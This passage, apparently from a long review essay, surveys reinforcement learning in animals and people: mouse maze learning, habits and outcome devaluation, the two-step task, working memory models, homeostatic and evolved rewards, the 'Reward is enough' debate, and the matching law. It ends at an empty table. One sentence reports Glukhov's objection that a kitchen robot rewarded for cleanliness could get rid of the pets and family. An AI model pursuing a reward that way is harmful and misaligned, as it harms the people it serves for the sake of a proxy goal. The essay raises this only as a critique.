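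In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined how quickly mice can learn a route. They connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left the mouse alone for seven hours. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end had a port that gave a drop of water when poked, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice had water in the cage and got none in the maze.

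The shortest route from the entrance to the water requires six correct decisions in a row, each among three options (two ways on and one way back). A mouse choosing at random would manage this about once in 729 attempts. All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drops their rate of wrong turns had fallen to roughly 37% of its initial level. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips from the entrance to the water were perfect. A mouse typically needs thousands of trials to learn the usual laboratory task, in which it chooses between two responses to a stimulus.

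The mice weren't simply following a scent trail. When the experimenters rotated the maze by 180 degrees, so that any marks in it led to the wrong dead end, three of four mice still went to the water first. The fourth visited the wrong place once before finding the water.

Some mice improved abruptly. One found the port after 75 seconds in the maze but didn't start drinking five times as often until 1,380 seconds. At 2,070 seconds it showed a different skill, as its long direct runs to the water from distant parts of the maze suddenly became five times as common. Rosenberg and colleagues found such jumps in at least five of the ten mice, while the others improved more gradually. Averaging all ten would have hidden the jumps and made it look as if every mouse learned a little from each drop.

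The mice in the maze may have learned quickly partly because their rewards were spaced out. The water port paused for 90 seconds between drops, and Burke and colleagues found that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart. But spacing doesn't explain how the mice learned the way home, because they got no water for going there. A mouse's first direct run back to the entrance almost always started from a dead end at the deepest level of the maze. The route home often had little in common with the route in, so the mouse was not just retracing its steps.

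In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, tested mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional maze. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the mouse builds a model of its surroundings, which is close to Tolman's view. More surprisingly, mutant mice without a neocortex or a hippocampus, the structure researchers most often associate with cognitive maps, could do everything the normal mice could. They learned later, mainly because they explored less efficiently.

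### Working for food the animal no longer wants

An animal that knows what its actions lead to doesn't always use that knowledge. The standard way to check whether it does is the outcome-devaluation test, which Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed in the early 1980s. The test has four steps.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a food, such as sugar pellets.
2. The experimenter takes the lever away and makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by giving it an injection that causes nausea after it eats them. Control rats get the same injection at another time, so they still like the pellets.
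3. The experimenter checks that the rat now refuses the pellets.
4. The lever comes back, but pressing it produces nothing.

The last step has to be run without pellets, because if pressing still produced them, the rat could learn afresh that it leads to something nasty. Without pellets, it can press less than the control rats only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever gives pellets and that it no longer wants them. A rat in the two-armed maze makes the same model-based calculation when it has seen the empty food cup and turns the other way. A model-free rat has stored only that pressing is good, and during the test this changes only after it has pressed many times without reward.

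Christopher Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on practice. Rats that had earned pellets with 100 presses pressed less after the pellets had become unpleasant, but rats that had earned them with 500 presses went on pressing about as much as the controls, even though they would not eat the pellets. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit.

The optimality claim is false for these overtrained rats during the test, since they work for something they don't want. Their pressing is also evidence against the motive claim, at least for this behaviour, because a rat pressing to get something good should have stopped. But overtraining doesn't always have this effect. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods tend to remain goal-directed even after long practice.

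Researchers have had much more trouble producing the effect in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed a button for a snack over three days kept pressing after eating their fill of it, while people with one day's practice cut back. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which longer training failed to make people more habitual. *Habits Need Time* (2025) argues that when people seem to form habits after short training, the test is probably flawed. People seem to have plenty of habits in everyday life, so the failures may have more to do with laboratory conditions. An hour or even a few days of pressing buttons is little practice compared with years of driving the same way to work, and people who know they are being tested probably pay more attention than usual.

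The test also does not establish what a habit is. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* gives the influential account that a habit is a model-free choice driven by a stored average of past reward. But a rat that pressed only because it had pressed so often before, with no stored value, would produce the same test results. Thorndike proposed a law of exercise, which held that repetition strengthens a response, alongside his law of effect.

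### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a test that measures both kinds of choice in people without making anything unpleasant. In a popular version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, and ship B's odds are reversed. On each planet the player chooses between two aliens, each of which may give treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

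The informative trials are those where a ship makes its rarer journey. Suppose ship A takes the player to the purple planet and an alien there gives treasure. A model-free player is now more likely to choose A again, because that choice was rewarded. A model-based player should switch to ship B, because purple now seems more attractive and B is the usual way to get there. If the player estimates that the best alien on purple gives treasure 60% of the time and the best on red 40%, the chance of treasure is (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.46 with ship A and (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 with ship B.

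In the 2011 experiment, people's choices fell between the predictions of the two methods. Treasure made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was smaller after a rare journey. Daw and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a weighted mixture of the two methods, and many later studies have used the weight to measure how far someone relies on habit.

This reading has several problems. Wouter Kool and colleagues showed in 2016 that planning earns hardly any more treasure than model-free choice in the original version of the task, so a person with a low weight may be sensibly saving effort. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a player can look like a planner by following a learned rule, such as "after treasure on purple, take B", without any calculation. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that planners who misunderstand the task can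 look partly model-free, and that people given clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like planners.

If the two-step task and the other tests all measured a general tendency to act from habit, people who scored high on one should score high on the rest. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six such tests, including Kool's version of the two-step task, and found that most of the correlations were near zero or negative. The correlation between the fitted parameters of the two-step task and those of another test was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.02.

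Some researchers conclude that the problem is the division into two competing systems. Collins and Cockburn argued in 2020 for studying more basic components of learning instead. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) proposes that habits and goals cooperate, so that an animal evaluates a whole sequence of movements by its result and then performs the sequence automatically. On that view, a rat can deliberately choose to go for food and still run the route without thinking about each turn.

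### Memory and repetition in place of value

A model-free learner can also fit behaviour that other processes produce. *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* (Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins, 2021) gives an example from children and teenagers who learned which button went with which picture. When the researchers fitted a standard model-free learner, its learning rate rose with age in blocks with five pictures but not in blocks with three. The contradiction disappeared when they added working memory to the model. With three pictures, participants could mostly remember the right buttons, so the fitted learning rate was largely a measure of memory.

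*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested whether people show any model-free value learning once working memory is accounted for. The study analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people saw pictures one at a time, pressed one of three keys and found out immediately whether they were right. The correct key for each picture never changed. Each block had two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. People can easily hold two pictures in working memory but have difficulty with six, so the effects of any slower process should appear in the blocks with more pictures.

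Collins examined which wrong keys people pressed. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from feedback should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this well in small sets. In four of the five datasets with six-picture sets, their errors in those sets no longer seemed to depend on which wrong key they had tried before. In two datasets, people who made errors late in a block tended to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

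Models that combined working memory with value learning could not reproduce this. Even when the value learner ignored negative feedback completely, the memory component still made the model avoid past mistakes more than people did. The model that fitted best in all six datasets, on a measure that penalises extra parameters, had a slow component that treats "incorrect" the same as "correct" and strengthens whichever key the person presses for that picture.

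A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the strength of each key starts at one third and the learning rate is 0.3. After someone presses the same wrong key twice, a value learner lowers it to 0.23 and then 0.16. Collins's habit component raises it to 0.53 and then 0.67. (In the fitted model, errors can produce smaller changes than correct presses, but in the same direction.)

A component like this can't learn anything useful by itself. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, it performed at chance however often the better option was rewarded. When working memory also contributed, it tipped choices towards the better option, and the habit component strengthened whichever option was chosen more often. The result looked much like ordinary value learning. Most laboratory tasks offer only two options, and with only one wrong choice available, it is hard to tell this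 combination from value learning. Greenstreet and colleagues' mice, whose dopamine strengthened a choice whether or not it was rewarded, may use a similar mechanism. Language models also show a bias towards actions that occur often.

Feedback that is always truthful might encourage people to rely on memory. The seventh dataset partly addresses this objection. Its 34 participants got truthful feedback only 92% or 77% of the time, so averaging over several trials was useful, but a model combining memory and habit still fitted the data best.

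### The case for keeping value learning

Collins concedes that the results do not rule out a model that combines working memory, habit and value learning. This model fitted worse than the one with two components, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors. Value learning might therefore still occur but contribute little to these choices. Other experiments of the same kind give this idea some support. When people are tested long after training and without feedback, so that working memory can't help, their choices fit standard accounts of reinforcement learning.

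Drug studies support the same conclusion. According to PsyPost's *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought*, people improved more with each correct response on methylphenidate, which raises dopamine levels, than on a placebo. In a model with both memory and value learning, the drug increased the learning rate of the value component. This is suggestive, but if the drug instead strengthened habits faster, people would also improve faster once memory had made most of their responses correct. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the drug also makes people repeat their mistakes.

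Work on other tasks suggests that the standard model is too simple, but does not establish that Collins's replacement is right. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) built models in which neural networks could take over one part of the learning process at a time, and fitted them to a large set of human choices. The successful models needed flexible memories of past events as well as a running estimate of reward. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examined people choosing repeatedly among four options worth 1 to 100 points. In its best account, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, as one would expect of working memory, while the values of the other options drift gradually towards an average of recent rewards. If this is right, people in that task learn values gradually only for the options they do not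 choose.

### Whether a learner can do without value

Neuroscientists also dispute whether the brain represents value at all. Recordings had seemed to show that some neurons in the striatum track the value of particular actions. In 2018 Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein applied the usual analyses to recordings from unrelated experiments and found "value" neurons there too. Firing rates and estimated values both drift slowly, so they often correlate by chance. Other critics doubt that the brain values food, safety and company on a common scale.

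Some of the critics favour policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly instead of storing values and choosing by them. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, accept much of the criticism but argue that this solution doesn't work. One simple policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, waits until the run is over and then, for each action the learner took, changes the policy by

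Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and α is the learning rate. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. R is the total discounted reward the learner collected from that action onwards, which is an estimate of the action's value. The learner uses R to update θ and then discards R.

The rat in the two-armed maze shows why R is needed. With γ at 0.9, R is 2 for turning left and 2.43 for turning right, so the method learns to favour the right arm. If the rat used only the immediate reward, which is 2 for left and 0 for right, it would learn to turn left. Fox and Loewenstein note that some variants keep a decaying trace of recent states and actions instead of computing R, but the value can still be recovered from what they store.

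Immediate reward is enough only in bandit tasks, where a choice doesn't affect later opportunities. Psychologists use these tasks so often that policy-gradient methods can seem to need only reward. Collins's experiments have the same limitation, because pressing a key did not affect which picture came next. They are evidence against a slowly updated average of past outcomes, but they can't show how people learn when a good choice is rewarded several steps later.

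Neither method is clearly simpler. A value-based learner can update at every step and then discard that step, whereas REINFORCE has to store the whole run until the rewards have arrived. Researchers who compare models by counting adjustable parameters overlook this difference in memory use, which would matter to an animal.

Fox and Loewenstein conclude that the assumptions to question are those in the objective. Both methods need value because they try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, which is how value is defined. This definition assumes that the learner can observe its state fully, discounts at a constant rate and cares only about the average result. There is evidence against each of these assumptions in animals.

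Suppose a bird needs three worms by dusk to survive the night and has time for one more choice, between one worm for certain and an even chance of two or none. Both options give one worm on average, but a bird that already has two worms should take the certain one, while a bird that has only one should gamble. A theorist can explain both choices within the standard framework by including the number of worms in the bird's state and making survival the reward instead of worms. This keeps the algorithm but changes the objective, and an experimenter who still treated worms as the reward would see no reason for either bird to prefer one option.

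## Where an animal's reward comes from

Standard reinforcement learning treats reward as a number that the environment sends to the learner through a separate channel. When an engineer trains a program to play a video game, for example, the reward can be the game's score. But an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out how good they are. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox.

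An animal's reward function must be a product of evolution, and the animal's own body has to compute it. Reward can't simply be survival or reproduction, although natural selection depends on both. An animal learns nothing from its own death, and offspring arrive too late to be a useful reward for learning to forage. Its rewards have to be things it can sense sooner, and those may be imperfect guides to survival and reproduction.

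### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal level. The body's distance from its set points is the drive:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

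Here H is the body's present state, hᵢ is the level of one quantity and h*ᵢ is its set point. The constants n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. If a meal changes the body's state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If hunger is the only need, and n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the energy shortfall. Suppose a food pellet raises a rat's energy by 2 units. If the rat is 10 units short, the pellet lowers its drive from 100 to 64, a reward of 36. If the rat is 2 units short, the same pellet lowers its drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. A rat already at its set point would overshoot, and its reward would be −4. This explains how a full stomach makes food less valuable, which the devaluation experiments left open.

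Other needs also affect the reward. If the hungriest rat is also 10 units short of water, the pellet's reward drops from 36 to about 23, because thirst now makes up much of the drive and food doesn't relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses interest in satisfying another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

In this theory, an animal that maximises its discounted reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drive at successive steps, the rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on, and their discounted sum works out as

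D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives small, with the nearest counting most. If γ is 1, the drives between the first state and the last cancel out, so a rat that starved for a week and then recovered would get as much reward as one that ate regularly. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount the future to stay healthy, which adds a fourth interpretation of discounting to Jensen's three.

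Richard Sutton said in an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021), that homeostasis and reward maximisation could be seen as opposites, since homeostasis drives an error to zero and reward maximisation makes a number as large as possible. The formula reconciles them by using the reduction in the error as the reward to maximise.

The theory also covers what an animal does before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In one experiment, animals received an alcohol injection after the same cue every day for eight days, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response because it kept them nearer their set point.

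Keramati and Gutkin also want to avoid the circular definition in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Body temperature and blood sugar are measurable, so an experimenter could in principle fix the reward function before watching the behaviour, as any test of the optimality claim requires. But the experimenter still has to choose the constants, and they affect what the theory predicts. In the earlier example, a bird has one worm and needs three by dusk. With the squared drive, a certain worm gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 and the gamble on two worms or none gives 2 on average, so the bird plays safe and dies overnight. Juechems and Summerfield think that risky foraging at dusk fits the theory well, with the energy needed for the night as the set point. It does if drive is the square root of the shortfall, but then a pellet would be worth less to a hungrier rat, and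 no single exponent can make the bird gamble and also make the pellet worth more to a hungrier rat.

### Tasting instead of measuring

Digestion takes time, yet dopamine neurons respond to juice at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce drive. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced another, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water by mouth switched to the new key, although related tests found that water quenches thirst equally well by either route.

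If reward depends on an estimate, a misleading taste can produce reward without meeting any need. Animals will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, and exaggerated imitations of natural stimuli can mislead them similarly. Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward for fatty and sugary foods, and their simulated animals then overeat and settle above the set point. The bonus has some biological support, since such foods stimulate the brain's opioid system, but the theory does not predict which foods should have one or how large it should be.

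The theory has had some success with dopamine. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both the taste and whether the animal is short of sodium.

### Goals as set points

A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and nothing to a committed vegetarian. A modeller can treat hunger as part of the learner's environment, but Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for moods and moral convictions. They propose that people form new set points for things like money, health and status, and value an action by how much closer it brings them to one. On this account, a student who has decided to become a lawyer will value revising for exams without comparing every possible future.

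Some of their evidence comes from a brain imaging study in which people made a series of separate gambles. The best choice each time was the gamble with the highest expected payoff, so people had no reason to keep track of their winnings, and the experimenters never displayed the total. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, still tracked the total. Tracking it would be useful to someone whose next choice depends on how much they already have.

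In another experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They were paid for the number they had of whichever animal was scarcer, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended about equally on what the experimenters offered and on which animal was in short supply. This is weaker evidence for set points, because people earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, and anyone who only wanted money would have done the same.

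Juechems and Summerfield accept that set points don't explain everything, such as why someone takes an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach. A bigger difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. An experimenter can measure blood sugar, but if a theorist can add a new set point for everything a person tries to do, the theory can explain any behaviour.

### Rewards that serve fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the question of which rewards evolution should favour as a search problem. A fitness function scores a learner's whole life, while the reward function guides its learning during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the learner the highest expected fitness across the environments it might be born into, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

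Singh and colleagues tested the idea on simulated animals in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved hunger for one step and added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and thirst came back with a probability of 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, testing each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

Many of these rewards beat any reward based on fitness alone, and all that did so penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and between 0.5 and 1 for the rare moments without hunger. The 0.04 difference between the first two values was close to ideal. When the penalty for thirst was much larger, the animals spent so much effort avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

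A learner with unlimited time would not need the penalty for thirst, because the value of food would eventually spread back to water, as the value of juice spreads back to a light in temporal-difference learning. An inborn dislike of thirst saves a short-lived learner some of that learning. The dislike can be inborn because water is useful in every environment, but each animal still has to learn where to find it.

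In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box had just opened, whether or not it held food. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food arrived they were ready to eat it. Animals with a reward based on fitness had to start learning then.

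Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that curiosity and play are rewarding from birth, as food is, because they helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce. The only rewards they tried in their simulation depended on hunger and the state of the boxes, so the simulated curiosity was just a liking for opening boxes. Still, a similar inborn reward for exploring might explain why Tolman's rats learned about a maze that held no food. Such a reward also complicates the optimality claim, because an observer who assumed that food was the only reward would conclude that the simulated animals wasted half their lives opening boxes.

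### One signal for several skills

In all these models, an animal has a single reward signal. Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that a songbird needs more than one, because it has to learn both to sing and to divide its time between practising and foraging.

Suppose a songbird's brain scores each song from 0 to 10 and uses the score as the reward, while foraging gives a reward of 4. A beginner that scores 2 will forage instead of practising, and an expert that scores 9 will practise all day. The brain could instead make practice more rewarding when the song is bad, by setting the reward to 10 minus the score. The beginner then gets 8 for practising, but the part of its brain that controls the voice gets more reward for singing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a poor singer that improves slowly would get little reward from practice even though it needs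 practice most.

Byrnes's solution is two reward signals. The part that controls the voice gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song is poor. Byrnes, citing Fee and Goldberg (2011), says real songbirds have this arrangement.

In principle, a single reward signal could be enough, since a bird rewarded only for mating might practise its song if it could foresee how the song would eventually attract a mate. Byrnes's objection is about what evolution can feasibly build into a bird. He doubts that most birds can think that far ahead, or that genes could single out a thought as abstract as wanting to sing well and make it rewarding.

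A single reward signal would also train perception badly. Suppose one signal trained a person's whole brain, and on a camping trip this person heard scuttling, looked up and saw a huge spider. If the signal made everything that led to this moment less likely, it would discourage camping trips, but also looking up at strange noises and recognising spiders. Byrnes concludes that the senses must learn in some other way, mainly by predicting what comes next. The dopamine signal for unexpected movements that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice fits the idea that the brain has several teaching signals.

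Even if one signal were enough for each animal, that signal might differ between animals. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, point out that members of a species differ consistently in how they trade speed against accuracy, or cooperation against competition, but that reinforcement learning models usually describe only the best or the average learner.

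Suppose one bird finds 10 good seeds a minute but also swallows 3 bad ones, and a more careful bird finds 6 good seeds and no bad ones. Neither could do better on one count without doing worse on the other, so both are on what economists call a Pareto front. If a bad seed cancels out one good seed, the fast bird is ahead 7 to 6. If it cancels out two, the careful bird is ahead 6 to 4. A model fitted to the average of the two birds would describe neither.

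Each bird could still have a single reward function of its own. Govoni and colleagues accept that a single objective may describe many cases. They also list other reasons animals differ, including chance early experiences, so an experimenter can't infer from different behaviour alone that two animals have different rewards.

### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a much bigger claim for the single signal, that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that only wanted to minimise its hunger would still need to recognise good nuts, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they were. Even a reward as arbitrary as one for each round pebble collected might lead a learner to study the tides, persuade people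 to help and found a pebble-collecting company.

Silver and colleagues' main practical example is AlphaZero, a program from the late 2010s that learned Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence without being rewarded for either. They conjecture that learning by trial and error in a rich enough world would also produce general intelligence, but they don't say how long it would take.

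The main objection is that the thesis may be empty. If we assign a reward of 0 to whatever an animal does in each situation and −1 to anything else, the animal maximises reward perfectly. The same would be true of a squirrel that buried stones. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that it is presented without specific evidence.

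Silver and colleagues agree that a reward chosen for the purpose can produce any behaviour. Their stronger claim is that many simple rewards, chosen without intelligence in mind, would each produce intelligence in a complex world. That claim could be false, and animals provide a rough test of it. Hunger has driven them for hundreds of millions of years, in the world that supposedly demands intelligence, but only humans have developed the abilities needed to found a company. Silver and colleagues could reply that a squirrel's small brain limits how well it can maximise reward, and that its body counts as part of its environment. Both points are reasonable, but they make it hard to say what animal behaviour would count against the thesis.

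Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, doubts that even a perfect maximiser would develop the abilities. Another of Silver and colleagues' examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which they say must learn language to predict messes and social skills to stop children from making them. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, which would keep the kitchen clean without requiring language or social skills.

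Byrnes objects that the paper doesn't separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. Its thesis is trivially true if evolution counts as maximising reward, since evolution did produce intelligence. But Byrnes thinks the thesis is mostly false as a claim about how animals learn within a lifetime, since their brains also learn by prediction and from several different signals.

Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, answered a similar objection in the AIhub interview by saying that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. An animal may well need a model of the world to get its reward, and the need for reward drives it to build one. This answers the criticism about how brains learn, but it turns the thesis into a claim about what is optimal for an ideal learner. Sutton also said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which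 leaves little that an experiment on squirrels could test.

Language models haven't settled the question either. Silver and colleagues argued that imitating human data could not be enough for general intelligence, and developers now train these models with reward. But the models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, so reward can't explain everything they can do.

### Goals that reward cannot express

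Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about goals rather than abilities, is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) gives the mathematical conditions under which this is true.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can capture a learner's goals only if the learner's preferences obey five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns timing. One of the four, completeness, requires the learner to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. No reward function captures the goals of someone who thinks happiness and justice have no common scale.

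Another axiom, independence, rules out some attitudes to risk. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose winning nothing has a reward of 0, $1 million has a reward of u₁ and $5 million has a reward of u₅. The first choice requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, or 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. The second requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁, which contradicts the first.

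A single reward can reflect several needs, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which combines hunger and thirst into one number. But *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes Silver and colleagues' view that methods with several separate rewards are only for special cases.

A reward that depends only on the present state and action also cannot express some very simple tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined three ways of specifying a task, such as listing the acceptable behaviours, and proved that each can specify tasks that no such reward function can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists.

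In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate give "always go in the same direction" as a simple example of a task that no Markovian reward function can express. Suppose always flying north and always flying south both earn a bird the maximum reward. Then north and south must both be best actions in every field. A bird that flies north from one field and south from the next chooses a best action each time, so it also earns the maximum, although it has failed the task. Such a reward function also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because if all three are equally good, always playing rock is just as good as mixing them.

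Silver and colleagues' definitions can handle both examples because they let reward depend on everything that has happened so far. If the bird's state includes the direction of its first flight, a penalty for turning is enough. An opponent who notices patterns will beat a player who always plays rock, so mixing the three moves earns more. Both solutions add history to the state, as counting worms did for the bird at dusk, but learning becomes harder if the learner has to remember much. A bird whose state included every flight it had made would never be in the same state twice, so it could not use the values it had stored for earlier states unless it could tell which parts of its history mattered.

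## Following the better payoff and earning less

An animal whose reward depends on its earlier choices needs some record of them to choose well. Without one, it can take the more rewarding option at every choice and still earn less in total than it could. Psychologists found this mistake through studies of how pigeons divide their pecks between two keys.

### The matching law

*Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (Herrnstein, 1961) describes three hungry pigeons that could peck a red or a white key for four seconds' access to grain. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, in which a timer made a reward available after an irregular wait and the reward stayed available until the pigeon collected it. Pecking faster therefore earned little extra grain. Herrnstein varied the average waits but kept the total at 40 rewards an hour. At one stage, one key offered a reward every 1.8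 minutes on average and the other every 9 minutes, or about 33 and 7 an hour.

The pigeons divided their pecks in much the same proportions. A key that supplied 83% of the rewards got roughly 83% of the pecks, and the largest discrepancy at any stage was about 8%. This is the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the pigeon gets from them.

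The close fit depended on a rule that no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a pigeon switched keys. When Herrnstein removed this delay, two pigeons that got about 66% of their rewards from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on it. He thought this happened because the first peck after a switch now sometimes produced food, which rewarded switching itself.

Researchers have since found approximate matching in many species, including wild pied wagtails, according to *The active time model of concurrent choice*. They usually fit a more general formula:

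B₁ / B₂ = b × (R₁ / R₂)ᵃ

Here *b* measures bias towards one option and *a* measures sensitivity to reward. Strict matching requires both to be 1, but *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* puts *a* at about 0.8 in animals. With that value and no bias, a key that gives a reward five times as often as the other gets only 3.6 times as many pecks, or 78% of all pecks instead of 83%. Psychologists call this undermatching, and *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that most studies find it.

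### When matching earns the most

Occasional visits to the poorer key are worthwhile on a variable-interval schedule, though they can look like a mistake. The longer the pigeon stays away from a key, the more likely it is that a reward is waiting there. Matching is the best or nearly the best way to divide visits between the keys. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* notes that researchers find strict matching most consistently in tasks of this kind. Nectar refills in a similar way after a bee has emptied a flower, so matching may also serve animals well outside the laboratory.

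Even undermatching may make sense if reward rates change. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* studied monkeys that chose between two coloured targets for water while the experimenters changed the reward rates without warning, typically every 100 to 200 trials. The paper attributes the monkeys' departures from matching to learning over several timescales at once. A monkey that still gives some weight to old reward rates will favour the currently better target less strongly, but a short run of luck is also less likely to mislead it.

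Matching does badly when only one of the options refills. On a variable-ratio schedule, each peck has some chance of producing food, so nothing accumulates while the pigeon is away. Suppose one key is on a variable-ratio schedule that yields one reward per minute of pecking, and the other is on a variable-interval schedule that makes a reward available every two minutes on average. A pigeon that spends a tenth of its time on quick visits to the interval key can collect nearly all the rewards there and earn about 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 rewards a minute. A pigeon that matches will split its time equally and earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

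Researchers have tested rats and pigeons on this combination in about half a dozen experiments. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports that the animals typically came close to matching and lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. In a variant by Leonard Green and colleagues, the pigeons' choices fell between matching and the best policy. The optimality claim is therefore false for these animals if reward means food, though an animal that also found pecking tiring would have a reason to prefer the interval key.

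### How a better option can lower income

Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980 that matching results from a simpler process, which they called melioration. The animal drifts towards whichever option has the higher local rate of reward, meaning the reward from that option divided by the time spent on it. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives the formal version:

dp/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

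Here p is the share of choices for option 1, v₁ and v₂ are the local rates, and f is an increasing function that is zero when the rates are equal. If the animal uses both options, p stops changing when R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, which rearranges into the matching law.

Melioration leaves out the effect of today's choices on tomorrow's rates. Suppose an animal chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of its last ten choices that went to A. A pays 0.7 − 0.5x and B pays 0.6 − 0.5x, so A is always better by 0.1. An animal that keeps choosing A with frequency x has an average income of

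x(0.7 − 0.5x) + (1 − x)(0.6 − 0.5x) = 0.6 − 0.4x

| Recent share of A | A pays | B pays | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
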